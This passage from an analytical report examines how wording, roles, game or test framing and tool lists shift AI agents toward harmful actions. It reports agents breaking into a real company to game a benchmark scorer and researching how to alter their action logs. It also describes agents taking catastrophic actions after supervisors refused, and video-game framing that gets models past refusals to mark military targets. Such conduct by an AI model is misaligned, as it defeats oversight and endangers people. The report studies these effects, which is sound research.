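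The same rewrite sometimes weakened the effect of the ethical prompt. In Gemini 3.5 Flash, the ethical prompt lowered the nuclear setting by 22.5 points on its own, but by only 3.1 points when combined with the real-world version. No combination of changes reliably prevented models from raising the setting.

### Inherited reasoning as a frame

The remaining change removed the model's written reasons for its recent decisions and added no new instruction. The game's prompt normally includes both the decisions and the reasons at each turn, as a short-term memory, though in the replays a different model had usually written the reasons. Removing them while keeping the decisions lowered the nuclear setting by 7.1 points on average. Gemma-4 and MiniMax-M2.7 responded only to this change.

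Inherited reasoning can act as a frame because it describes the current situation in the words of someone who has already chosen a course. The prompt reports the sizes of the armies and the state of each city, but the inherited reasoning might also include the claim that the country faces a final assault or a last chance to survive. The new model reads this description as its own earlier judgement, so keeping to that course looks consistent and changing it requires an explanation.

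The models' reasoning gives this account some support. Removing the inherited reasons lowered the odds of crisis or urgency language by about 60%. When the ethical prompt was present, removing them also raised the share of reasoning records with explicitly ethical terms from 29% to 48%. Among the records that Chen and colleagues coded in detail, only about 6% of those from prompts with the inherited reasons cited them in favour of nuclear weapons, so someone who relied on a model's own explanation would usually miss their effect.

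This is the closest of the three changes to a strict framing effect, because the map, rules and available actions stayed the same. But the old reasons can also contain plans. One model suggested in a note that a Persian naval attack "may justify tactical nuclear response" if a certain city was about to fall. Another model read the note after the city had fallen and wrote, "If there was ever a justification, it's now." The second model was following a conditional plan as well as responding to alarming language.

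An experimenter could separate these influences by replacing the alarming note with a calm one that contains the same plan and defends the same setting. Presenting the original note as another adviser's opinion would test whether its effect depends on the model believing it wrote the note. The distinction matters in practice for agents that keep notes. If the delivery agent once wrote that the second team was "the enemy", it could reread that description at every later step, even after the developer had removed all military language from the system prompt.

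### Comparing the weight of facts and wording

Chen and colleagues coded the considerations in 880 reasoning records that contained explicit ethical terms. The nuclear setting was about 21 points higher when a model mentioned a desperate situation, about 23 points lower when it reasoned that nuclear weapons would hinder its path to victory, and 10 points lower when it judged its conventional forces sufficient. The first two differences are more than twice the average effect of the ethical prompt or of removing the old reasons. However, the researchers did not assign these considerations at random. A model that cites a desperate situation may really be in one, or it may be justifying a choice it would have made anyway.

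A conjoint experiment can measure the weights more directly. Researchers vary several features of a scenario at random and estimate how much each one changes the decision. For a military intervention, they could set the chance of success at 30% or 70%, set expected casualties at low or high, and call the other side either "the enemy" or "the other government". Suppose, using invented figures, that the higher chance of success raised support for intervention by 25 points and the word "enemy" raised it by 3. The label would have a real effect, but a modest change in the odds could outweigh it. The comparison would depend on the range of facts tested, since a change from 30% to 35% would probably matter much less than a change from 30% to 70%.

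### Why nuclear use is rare in one test and common in another

All eight models in the benchmark recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of their answers, whereas Payne's war games reached the nuclear-use range of his escalation ladder in 20 of 21 cases. Part of the gap comes from counting different things. The benchmark's figure is a share of single decisions, while Payne's is a share of whole games, each of which needs only one such decision. If two players make 20 decisions each, and every decision carries an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use is

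1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55.

A chance of about 7% per decision would be enough to bring nuclear use into 95% of games.

Decisions in a game can raise the risk further because each side responds to the other's earlier threats, so later decisions may be much more dangerous than early ones. The benchmark involves only one recommendation. The *Civilization V* replays fall in between, with a long history but only one new decision. Their outcome is also different, since a high setting authorises nuclear weapons but does not launch them.

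Results also depend on which options the models are given. In the benchmark, models could show strength by threatening nuclear force without using it, and they did this in between 8% and 22% of their answers. In the scenario about the damaged arsenal, the only option for nuclear use was a first strike, while Payne's ladder also included more limited strikes. Chen and colleagues point out that some simulations make nuclear escalation a prominent choice, while others recorded no nuclear use because they offered no nuclear option.

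The objectives also differ. In the benchmark, models advised a government and had no condition for winning, while Payne's models led their countries and could gain territory by escalating.

Differences between models explain only some of the gap, because both studies tested GPT-5.2. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 of its nearly 30,000 answers about crises in the benchmark, but reached the nuclear-use range every time it faced a deadline in Payne's games. A low rate on single questions is therefore a poor guide to what the same model will do over a whole game with territory at stake and a deadline.

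## Role descriptions: guards, generals and subordinates

A developer can push an agent towards military behaviour by naming a role ("you are a retired general"), describing a temperament ("you are aggressive") or giving an instruction ("prefer attacking"). Only naming a role tests whether a model adds behaviour that nobody requested, and the evidence that it does is limited. Models playing prison guards used abusive language without being assigned a hostile personality, but they also had the goal of keeping control. Military personas made little difference in a conquest game unless the researchers added a questionnaire. Agents with a lower rank were slightly more likely to comply with unsafe requests.

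### Label, temperament and instruction

The three kinds of wording would support different conclusions if the delivery agent closed the road more often.

| Wording | Example | Likely reason for more road closures |
|---|---|---|
| Role label | "You are a retired general" | The model associates generals with forceful action |
| Temperament | "You are aggressive" | The model acts out a trait in the prompt |
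| Instruction | "Prefer closing the road to waiting" | The model does as it is told |

Real prompts often mix these. The premier of Beta in Payne's war games had an office, a country and an unpredictable personality, so his role was much more than a label. The pacifists and sociopaths in the Taiwan wargame differed only in temperament. Some labels also imply facts or permission, such as the name of a nuclear state in a crisis or the title "penetration tester" in security work.

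### A simulated prison

Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024), in *I Want to Break Free!*, had one copy of a model play a guard and another copy play a prisoner. They took the idea from the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, a disputed study in which students played the same roles.

In Campedelli and colleagues' study, the guard's prompt named its role and gave it the goal "Maintain control of the prison, avoiding rebellions and insubordination." The prisoner wanted either an extra hour in the yard or help to escape. An optional section gave each agent a personality. The abusive guard's version began "Be merciless, tough", while the respectful guard was told to be humane and law-abiding. Prisoners could be rebellious or peaceful. The researchers also added or removed a warning that the conversation might become abusive, and a statement that it was part of a replication of the Stanford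 experiment and could be stopped. Neither had much effect.

Each conversation had 19 messages, and the researchers ran every combination ten times with each of five open-weight models. Mistral and Mixtral confused the two roles in most conversations, for example by writing both sides of the dialogue. That left 993 usable conversations from Llama 3, Command R and Orca 2. A classifier estimated the probability that each message was toxic, and the researchers counted messages that scored above 0.5. They used OpenAI's moderation tool to score harassment and violence in the same way.

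Toxic and harassing language appeared even when neither agent had a personality, and the guard almost always produced more of it than the prisoner. The table shows how personalities changed the share of toxic messages. Its figures are the sums of the researchers' separate estimates for guards and prisoners.

| Personalities | Change from conversations without personalities |
|---|---|
| Abusive guard, rebellious prisoner | +36 points |
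| Abusive guard, peaceful prisoner | +28 points |
| Respectful guard, rebellious prisoner | −2 points |
| Respectful guard, peaceful prisoner | −10 points |

A share cannot fall below zero, so the last row suggests that roughly a tenth or more of the messages were toxic when the prompt gave no personalities. Campedelli and colleagues also suggest that a submissive prisoner may encourage abuse. Their design can't show this, because prisoners without a personality were paired only with guards without one.

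The experiment shows that a guard can produce anti-social language without having a hostile personality, but it does not isolate the effect of the word "guard". Every version kept the prison setting and the goal of control, and a goal that mentions rebellion and insubordination implies a troublesome prisoner. A more direct test would remove the goal, or give the same goal to a "residential supervisor" in the same building.

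The scores also measure words rather than actions. The closest thing to an action was the guard's answer to the prisoner's request, which human annotators labelled. Llama 3 guards granted the extra yard time in 65% of conversations, Command R guards in 51% and Orca 2 guards in 23%. Few prisoners escaped, mainly because most never asked to. When they did ask, guards agreed in about one conversation in six, judging by the published percentages. The annotators counted conditional answers, such as an offer to ask a supervisor, as agreement, so some of these guards had not committed themselves. Even so, the guard role did not reliably produce the refusals one would expect.

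### Generals and civilians in a conquest game

In *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025) tested roles in PERIL, a game similar to Risk in which players move armies to try to occupy the whole map. They started with 175,000 short character descriptions from a public collection. GPT-4o mini rated each one from −1 to +1 for strategic thinking, experience of combat or warfare, likely skill at PERIL and willingness to take risks. It also rated whether the text told the model to do something or to be somebody.

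An algorithm then picked the 50 personas whose ratings varied most widely. They included a retired CIA officer, a genealogist and a small child laughing at a street performer. The set was broad but did not contain matched groups of soldiers and civilians.

Before the game, each model set priorities for rules such as attacking when it had more units than the defender. Software, rather than the model, then picked each move at random, favouring moves that fitted the priorities. In one version, the model read the persona and wrote the priorities directly. In the other, it answered a personality questionnaire in character, and a fixed key turned the answers into priorities.

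With the questionnaire, GPT-4o's personas tended to win more if they had higher ratings for combat experience. The correlations in two tournaments were 0.41 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match. When the model set its priorities directly, the correlations were only 0.12 and 0.03, and most of the other models' correlations were also too small to be significant. Licato and colleagues conclude that persona text alone may change a model's style without changing its decisions much.

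The direct version is closer to an ordinary prompt, so this is evidence against a large effect of military roles. The direct players still differed from one another. The rankings of GPT-4o's direct players in two tournaments correlated at 0.52, compared with 0.28 for the questionnaire players, so some personas kept an advantage, but it had little to do with their military or strategic traits. GPT-4o seems to have written each set of priorities only once, so the advantage could have come from chance differences in those numbers.

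Even the questionnaire result is about winning, not aggression. A general might win by waiting until an attack is likely to succeed, and the ratings for risk-taking did not predict GPT-4o's results. In one tournament, the five best personas were a geopolitical strategist, a government land-use agency, a college football player, the retired CIA officer and somebody afraid of throwing things away. Many personas with combat experience are probably also strategic thinkers, so the result doesn't show that military experience itself helps. A better test would count attacks by a general and by an equally skilled civilian, such as a chess coach.

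### An instruction to attack

*LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) tested much more explicit wording. In Ludo, players race four pieces around a board and can send an opponent's piece back to its base by landing on it. The "aggressive" prompt both described the model as an aggressive player and instructed it to "prioritize capturing opponent pieces whenever possible", even at the expense of its own safety and progress.

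The table shows how often each model captured a piece on two sets of 40 boards. On the first set, no other move was especially attractive. On the second, the model could instead finish one of its own pieces. The rates exclude illegal moves.

| Model | Capture only: neutral | Capture only: aggressive | Capture or finish: neutral | Capture or finish: aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53% | 90% | 12% | 5% |
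| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55% | 67% | 0% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 15% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 22% | 16% | 95% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29% | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-Plus | 50% | 28% | 20% | 93% |

The instruction's effect was inconsistent even within one model. Qwen-Plus captured far more often when the alternative was to finish a piece, but apparently less often when nothing competed with the capture. With so few boards, changes of about 10 points could easily be due to chance. Haiku's capture rate rose by more than that, from 53% to 90%, but a prompt to play cautiously also raised it, to 85%, so most of the increase may come from having any persona at all.

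Some models may have been unable to find the capture. Jain and Kumar withheld the list of legal moves, so a model had to work out from numbered squares which piece could land on an opponent. On the first set of boards, a player choosing moves at random captured 45% of the time. Four of the six models captured less often than that even when told to attack, which looks more like poor calculation than restraint. Asking the models separately which piece could make a capture would show which explanation is right.

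In the same study, a sentence about past conflict changed some moves even though it gave no instruction. Models saw identical boards with a note saying either that an opponent had captured one of their pieces earlier or that there had been no conflict. Qwen-Plus chose a different move on 33% of the boards and DeepSeek on 20%, while the other four models changed at most 6% of their moves. Qwen-Plus's rate of retaliatory captures rose from 68% to 80%. The study did not measure how often harmless paraphrases change moves, so the mention of past conflict may not explain all of these changes.

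### Rank and unsafe requests

Military roles usually come with a rank, and a subordinate who isn't aggressive may still behave badly by obeying a harmful order. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, tested this with 14 pairs of roles, including principal and teacher, bishop and priest, and police captain and lieutenant. None of the pairs were soldiers, but the police officers are similar. Human raters agreed that 96.5% of the character pairs differed in status.

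One agent asked the other to do something models are supposed to refuse, ranging from telling a dirty joke to more serious requests, and a GPT-5 judge decided whether the other agent complied. Across six models, compliance ranged from 5.2% to 8.1% when the requester had lower status and from 7.4% to 11.5% when it had higher status, an increase of 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points depending on the model. Higher-status agents were also 1.6 to 6.4 points more persuasive in ordinary arguments.

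The effect had the same direction in all six models, but it is small and its size is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Vijjini and colleagues report an increase of 1.8 points instead of 3.4 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and 1.1 instead of 2.1 for the larger Llama model. Human annotators agreed with the judge in only about 80% of the cases they checked, and the judge might misclassify deferential refusals as compliance more often than blunt ones.

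Reversing the roles also changed both agents' ranks at once, since captains made requests only to lieutenants and lieutenants only to captains. The effect could come from the authority of the agent asking, the low rank of the agent answering, or both. Conversations between two captains and between two lieutenants would help separate these explanations.

In Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Vijjini suggests that models copy the dynamics of human conversations. The study gives this some support, because further training on human preferences hardly changed the gap in two models. But both had already been trained to follow instructions, so a comparison with models that had not yet had that training would be more informative.

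An earlier experiment adapted Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience study, in which people gave what they believed were severe electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. *PAVE* (2026), a paper on rule-breaking in simulated societies, reports that GPT-3 and GPT-4 also gave escalating shocks when they played the participants. Milgram's study is famous, so the models may have been reproducing accounts of it from their training data.

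An explicit instruction can matter more than the requester's rank, at least in some models. When Vijjini and colleagues defined harmful compliance in the prompt and told the models to avoid it, GPT-5's rate of harmful compliance fell to 0.2% for lower-status requesters and 0.3% for higher-status ones. Llama 3.1 8B's rates were still 5.3% and 6.8%, respectively.

### Restraint as part of a role

People associate soldiers with violence, but also with discipline, waiting for orders and sparing civilians. Armies also teach soldiers to refuse plainly unlawful orders. A model that learned about soldiers from human writing could draw on any of these norms, and which one shapes its behaviour may depend on the situation.

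There is little evidence that giving a model a military role reliably makes it show restraint. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), every model tested in a simulated conflict chose some civilian targets, in breach of the laws of war. The models differed in how often they did so, and the published findings include no civilian version of the simulation to show whether the military setting raised or lowered the rate. In the Taiwan wargame, by contrast, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both favoured holding fire unless fired upon. In the prison experiment, harassment disappeared when the prompt called for a respectful guard, even with a rebellious prisoner, but that restraint came from the explicit description rather than the guard role itself.

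Obedience can also either increase or reduce harm. An agent given the role of lieutenant may be more likely to carry out a captain's harmful order, but also quicker to stop when the captain tells it to. Vijjini and colleagues tested only unsafe requests, so their results cover compliance with harmful orders but not with orders to stop.

An experiment that measured only average aggression could miss these opposing effects. Suppose the civilian delivery agent closes the road in 12% of runs, whether or not its standing orders forbid it. Calling the agent a soldier might raise that rate to 20% without such orders and lower it to 4% with them. The average over equal numbers of runs in each situation would still be 12%, even though the label had changed behaviour in both. Experimenters would need to report the two situations separately and record how often the agent asks a superior before acting.

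## Agents told they are attacking, testing or playing a game

Security testing is one of the few fields where developers routinely tell agents to attack. In red-teaming, the owner of a system authorises an attack on it to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. The name comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. Prompts for this work use adversarial wording, but they usually also say that the attack is allowed or is only a test. Such claims can have a very large effect. When researchers described a military task as a video game, models that had mostly held back began to mark targets. There is much less evidence about the effect of attack vocabulary alone, because prompts that use it nearly always change the agent's objective, permission or access too.

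### Role and permission in red-team prompts

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods for red-teaming AI systems, of which 38 relied on people and 190 were automated. The instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words. One asked people to "make the AI behave badly", while another named a single area of risk and listed its subcategories.

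Instructions for agents typically assign a role, such as "expert red-teaming assistant", and then set the goal of getting another model to behave harmfully. They often exempt the agent from ethical constraints. Instructions for people usually start with the objective and frequently list things the testers must not do. Agents therefore tend to have broader permission than people doing similar work.

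Prompts include this permission because models often refuse to write attacks. Feffer and colleagues' attacking model refused when they let it reason before answering, so they switched its reasoning off. But as with the phrase "win at any cost", the effects of the role and the permission can't be separated when a prompt combines them.

### Comparing 45 instructions

To find out how much instructions matter, Feffer and colleagues started with five that Anthropic, Meta, KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute had used with human testers. A model rewrote each one to ask for harm to people's autonomy, physical harm or psychological harm, at three levels of detail, which gave 45 instructions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only the category, the middle one specified loss of life, and the narrowest added instructions for making a particular poison.

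The attacking model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attack prompts for each instruction, and an automated method refined them. Five models received the attacks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated every answer on a 10-point scale. A score of 6 or more counted as a successful attack. The table shows the success rates across the 20,812 usable answers.

| Property of the instruction | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Kind of harm named broadly / in more detail / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
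| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Without examples / with examples | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Without a definition of harm / with a definition | 18.7% / 15.1% |

All four properties had statistically significant effects, but only of about 2 to 7 percentage points. In the statistical model, the four together explain about 6% of the variation. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker something to imitate, while a definition may trigger a refusal by marking the request as harmful.

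They also estimated how much success varies with other choices. A typical change of target model multiplies the odds of success by 1.31, a typical change in the kind of harm by 1.24, and a typical change of template by 1.16, leaving aside the effects of examples and definitions. These changes would raise the average success rate from about 17% to about 21%, 20% and 19% respectively. Feffer and colleagues conclude that instructions matter nearly as much as the model under attack, but they count the kind of harm as part of the instruction. Asking for psychological instead of physical harm changes the objective, so the strict definition of a framing effect excludes it. Length is closer to wording, since a longer instruction can ask for the same thing.

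The sample is less informative than its size suggests. Whether an instruction had examples or definitions depended on its template, so those comparisons are between five templates that also differ in other ways, as Feffer and colleagues acknowledge. Their statistical model also has no term for the individual instruction, although answers to attacks from the same instruction are probably similar. With about 460 answers per instruction, a remaining correlation of just 0.01 would give a design effect of about 5.6. By this rough estimate, only the effect of length would remain clearly significant. The main patterns reappeared when a frontier model wrote the attacks, but that replication started from the same five templates.

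More specific requests for physical harm tended to succeed less often, especially against GLM-5.2, the most capable of the five targets. Attacks on it succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instruction named only physical harm, and about 5% of the time with either of the more detailed versions. Feffer and colleagues attribute this to refusals, since a request that names a severe harm is easier to recognise and refuse than a vague one. The effect was indirect, because the target received only the attack prompts produced from the instruction, not the instruction itself.

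The experiment did not vary warlike wording, the agent's role or the claim that ethical limits do not apply. It also measured how often the target gave way, not how aggressively the attacker behaved. A polite attack written under a neutral instruction could succeed more often than a hostile one written under a warlike instruction. The study is good evidence that instructions can change what a red-team exercise finds, but almost none about whether calling an agent an attacker makes it act more harmfully.

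### Attackers and defenders in a security competition

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches in which two teams of agents received identical vulnerable machines. Each team had one agent to attack the opponent's machine and another to protect its own. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, with prompts that set out their objectives and constraints.

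| | Red Team Agent | Blue Team Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Break into the other team's machine | Find and fix weaknesses in its own team's machine |
| Access at the start | The machine's network address | Full administrator access |
| Length of match | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Forbidden | Disabling services with floods of traffic, destroying systems | The same |
| Main measure of success | Gaining access: 13 of 46 (28.3%) | Fixing at least one weakness: 25 of 46 (54.3%) |

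The contest was designed to compare how well models attack and defend. The 26-point gap does not measure the effect of the words "red" and "blue", because the agents also had different tasks and different access, and an administrator can fix a machine more easily than a stranger can enter it. The gap also depends heavily on what counts as a successful defence. Only 23.9% of teams fixed a weakness while keeping their services fully available, and 15.2% did so while also keeping the attacker out. Neither rate is significantly different from the attackers' 28.3%.

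Blue agents were not always careful, despite their defensive role. They frequently changed settings that were not vulnerable, such as those for remote access, which sometimes disrupted the services they were supposed to protect. People occasionally had to redirect them. The 15-minute limit may also have led the agents to skip checks. As in Payne's war games, that would be a response to the deadline rather than the role.

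The effect of the role name in a security prompt is difficult to isolate because the prompt also sets the task, access, restrictions and time limit, each of which can affect how the agent acts. A better test would give the same agent the same access to the same machine and ask it to find a weakness without interrupting any service. Some prompts would call the agent an attacker and others an inspector. The experimenter could then count the actions that went beyond the task under each name.

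### Marking targets in drone images

*Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes tests in which a claim about the task had a much larger effect. Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov of Vals AI, an evaluation company, built a 3D scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, containing soldiers and armoured vehicles as well as civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. They saved images from almost 200 camera positions and asked models to mark targets in them, as if the images came from attack or observation drones. They did not ask the models to make strike decisions, which models typically refuse to do.

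In some runs, the prompt also described the task as a video game. The table shows how often three models marked at least one target with and without this description. The figures for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 come from IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed*, and those for GPT-6.1 Sol come from the Albanian outlet Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*.

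| Model | Plain request | Described as a video game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6% | 92% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36% | 82% |

Without the game description, these three models held back most of the time. Other models usually went ahead on plain requests. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* gives rates of 71% for Claude Opus 5.5, 73% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 79% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A game description could raise these rates much less than it could raise Astra's 6%.

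A response that marks one tank counts the same in this rate as one that marks a crowd of civilians. According to the Russian outlet CNews' *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (2026), OpenAI's models mostly refused plain requests or returned empty lists. The rate can't be turned into a refusal rate, because an empty list might be an unstated refusal or might mean that the model found nothing military in the image. The figures therefore show that the game description made models much more likely to take part, but not that it made them less careful about whom they marked.

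Vals AI did not measure how accurate the targeting was or whether it complied with the laws of war. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* adds that Vals AI tested commercial versions of the models, not any special versions that companies might supply to armed forces. Military versions could respond differently to the same requests.

### A school in satellite images

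Another test suggests that the game description works mainly by removing refusals. Vals AI showed models real satellite images of Minab, in Iran, where an elementary school stands next to a military complex. An American strike in February 2026 hit the school and killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. The models had to mark and rank military targets in the area.

IBTimes UK reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials with a plain request and in 23 of 32 with the game description. OpenAI's models never marked it with a plain request, but CNews reports that they did in up to 41% of responses with the game description. This difference would make sense if the description affects whether a model takes part, because Opus 5.5 had few refusals left to remove. It already marked some target in 92% of its satellite responses, according to NDTV. If the description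 had also made models more reckless, Opus 5.5 should have marked the school noticeably more often.

That comparison is too small to rule out a moderate increase in recklessness. With 32 trials in each condition, the 95% interval for Opus 5.5 runs from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 25. An agent might also mark the school because it recognises buildings poorly, rather than because it is indifferent to civilians.

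The remaining test showed models the consequences of their reports. A model looked at drone images of a battlefield and said whether people were visible in each one. When it reported people, it then received an image of the same place after a strike. Most models continued even when the image showed casualties. CNews reports that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra refused after several steps, but completed the task when the researchers described it as a game.

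Restyling the images had a similar effect. When the researchers made a sequence look like game graphics but kept the details that mattered for targeting, Opus 5.5's refusal rate fell from about 90% to about 20%, according to IBTimes UK. In one refusal quoted by CNews, Opus 5.5 wrote that the images were so realistic that it could not rule out real use. This stated reason may not be the true cause of the refusal, but it fits the drop in refusals when the images looked less real.

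### How a less serious description can increase action

Under the strict definition, telling a model that it is playing a game does not produce a framing effect, because it changes the apparent facts. If the claim were true, marking a target would hurt nobody. A model that believes the claim may be applying a sensible rule to false information. This is a safety problem because the person making the claim may be lying, and the model usually cannot check.

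The tests also show why military wording does not necessarily make agents more aggressive overall. Developers train models to refuse many requests involving weapons and violence. A serious military description makes such a request easier to recognise, so it can reduce action, while a description that makes the request seem less serious can increase it. In the three models in the table above, the realistic battlefield produced far less targeting than the game.

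Refusals can hide an effect in the opposite direction too. Suppose that under neutral wording, the delivery agent always accepts the task and closes the road in 12% of runs. Under military wording, it refuses the task in half of all runs and closes the road in 21% of the others. The overall rate with military wording is then

0.5 × 21% = 10.5%,

which is slightly lower than the neutral rate, although the agent is considerably more aggressive when it does act. Experimenters therefore need to report refusals separately from harmful actions. Even this does not make the comparison perfect, because the runs that remain after refusals may not be typical. If the agent refuses mainly in the most dangerous situations, the remaining runs will look safer than the full set would have.

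Telling a model that a situation isn't real does not always change its behaviour. In the simulated prison, telling agents they were in a replication of the Stanford experiment had little effect on abusive language, and in the *Civilization V* replays, stressing real-world stakes had no clear effect by itself. Saying that a situation isn't real probably matters most when a model would otherwise refuse because it thinks somebody could be harmed. The prison agents were already playing their roles, so there was little reluctance for the reminder to remove.

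Two more versions of the drone-image tests could help show which part of the game description raised participation. One would call the task an army training exercise, which keeps the military vocabulary but suggests that nobody will be hurt. The other would ask for the same people and vehicles in the same images, but for a civilian rescue service. If the training exercise raised participation as much as the game did, the likely cause would be the belief that nothing was at stake. If only the rescue version raised it, that would suggest the military purpose had been reducing participation. The rescue version would change the objective as well as the vocabulary, so it would test the effect of purpose and not of vocabulary alone.

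A model's training may matter as much as how the prompt describes the task. NDTV reports that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked a target in 6% of satellite responses, compared with 92% for Opus 5.5. The rate for xAI's Grok models fell from 44% to 13% over roughly the same period. Jaff and Ozerov link the change in Anthropic's models to a new constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. They point out that it no longer has the earlier version's emphasis on peacefulness. This explanation is possible, but successive models differ in many other ways, including how well they read images. The change shows that a result about military wording can go out of date within a year.

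### Agents that went beyond a security test

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's security evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their task was to exploit weaknesses in test software and retrieve a piece of data as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

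The agents' instructions concerned attacking software, and the agents went beyond the permitted target to attack a real company. The investigators described the motive as passing the benchmark, rather than continuing an attacking role. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark, and they looked for a general way to trick the automated scorer into passing them. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

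This conclusion is more plausible because the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. They did not rely on those answers because they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each one. Stolen answers would not have helped them pass that check. Still, inferring motive from written reasoning requires judgement, and the investigators had so many long transcripts that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. They described these agents as often unreliable.

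Knowing that they were in an evaluation seems to have directed these agents' effort towards the scorer, and it did not make them cautious. Some researched how to alter the records of their own actions. Telling an agent that a task is a test may therefore lead it to put the score ahead of the task, as well as suggest that nothing real is at stake.

Agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks, so a simple misunderstanding about permission is a poor explanation either way. The wording of the tasks may still have contributed. An attacking task was not enough by itself to cause the behaviour, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments and most never used the message board. But no comparison group had equally impossible tasks with civilian wording, so there is no way to tell from this incident whether such agents would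 have behaved better.

An experimenter could test the effect of wording in a sealed environment with no route to real systems. Half of the agents would be told to "attack" a program to reach a hidden file, and the other half to "recover" the same file from the same program, with identical tools and limits. Each group would get some solvable tasks and some impossible ones. If agents went outside their limits mainly on the impossible tasks, whatever the wording, the objective and the scoring would be the main causes. A higher rate among agents told to attack would be evidence that the wording also matters.

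## Weapon-like tools and the names of tools

Giving an agent a weapon-like tool might change how it behaves even if it never uses the tool, much as an untouched gun on a table was supposed to make students harsher. Models refuse fewer harmful requests when suitable tools are in view, and the wording of an offer can determine whether they accept a tool. But the tools in these experiments were useful for the task, and none of the studies described here tested a weapon-named tool that was irrelevant to it.

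### How a tool appears to an agent

A tool appears to a model only as text in its prompt. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the three parts that common tool-calling systems show to a model: a name, a description of what the tool does, and the arguments it needs. The delivery agent might see the name "close_road", the description "Closes a road to all traffic", and two arguments, the road and the number of hours. It does not see the program that closes the road. Renaming the tool "blockade" would not change how it works, but the model would see a different word at every step.

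Suppose the developer also adds a tool that disables trucks by remote control. It could affect the agent in three ways.

| Way the tool could matter | What it means for the delivery agent |
|---|---|
| Capability | The agent has a new way to stop the second team's trucks |
| Hint | The agent infers that the developer expects some trucks to need disabling |
| Association | Reading about disabling trucks makes hostile actions more likely, including ones that don't involve the tool |

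An agent that responds to the capability or the hint may be reasoning well. A response through association resembles the weapons effect, but the new weapons in League and Dawson's wargame were a capability.

### A nuclear strike on the list of actions

*Nuclear Deployed!* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of agents that could take a catastrophic action. It covered 12 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. In two scenarios, the agent acted for a country at war, trying to become the dominant power in one and to resist an invasion in the other. In two more, it worked in a biology laboratory, seeking scientific recognition in one and a genetic answer to a pandemic in the other. The war scenarios offered 13 actions, including four that deployed weapons, one of which was catastrophic. Each laboratory scenario also had exactly one catastrophic action, such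 as human gene-editing.

The agent had full authority to act. The prompt encouraged it to ask a supervisor before taking the catastrophic action if it felt unsure, but the supervisor always said no. A second model described what happened after each move. Xu and colleagues set the probability of a bad outcome at 75% to put the agent under stress. Each simulation ended when the agent took the catastrophic action or after 30 rounds.

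Each model played each scenario 100 times. Most models took the catastrophic action, at rates from 13% to 99%, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did so in the war scenarios. In those scenarios, the rates were generally higher when the agent was resisting an invasion than when its goal was dominance. Some agents took the action without requesting permission, and others requested it and took the action after it was refused. Reasoning models such as o1 had unusually high rates.

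Xu and colleagues describe this behaviour as autonomous because no prompt told the agents to use the weapon. But they deliberately built the scenarios so that an agent could not fully complete its task while staying harmless. The rates therefore measure how often models put the task first under heavy pressure. They can't isolate the effect of the weapon's presence, because the main experiments had no version without it. Such a version could show whether having the weapon on the list makes an agent quicker to use the other three.

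Further experiments with GPT-4o changed the rules or the descriptions:

- When the system prompt required permission for the catastrophic action, it became rare. Xu and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations per scenario, and no scenario produced more than ten such actions under either of the supervisor's replies, a refusal or a noncommittal answer.
- When the list included an extra action for abandoning the task, catastrophic actions fell significantly, though they remained frequent.
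- When the text called the catastrophic action more effective, the agent took it more often. When the text described worse consequences, the agent took it less often.

This pattern suggests that GPT-4o treated the weapon mainly as a means to an end. The result with the extra exit also shows that adding a harmless option can change how often an agent picks a harmful one.

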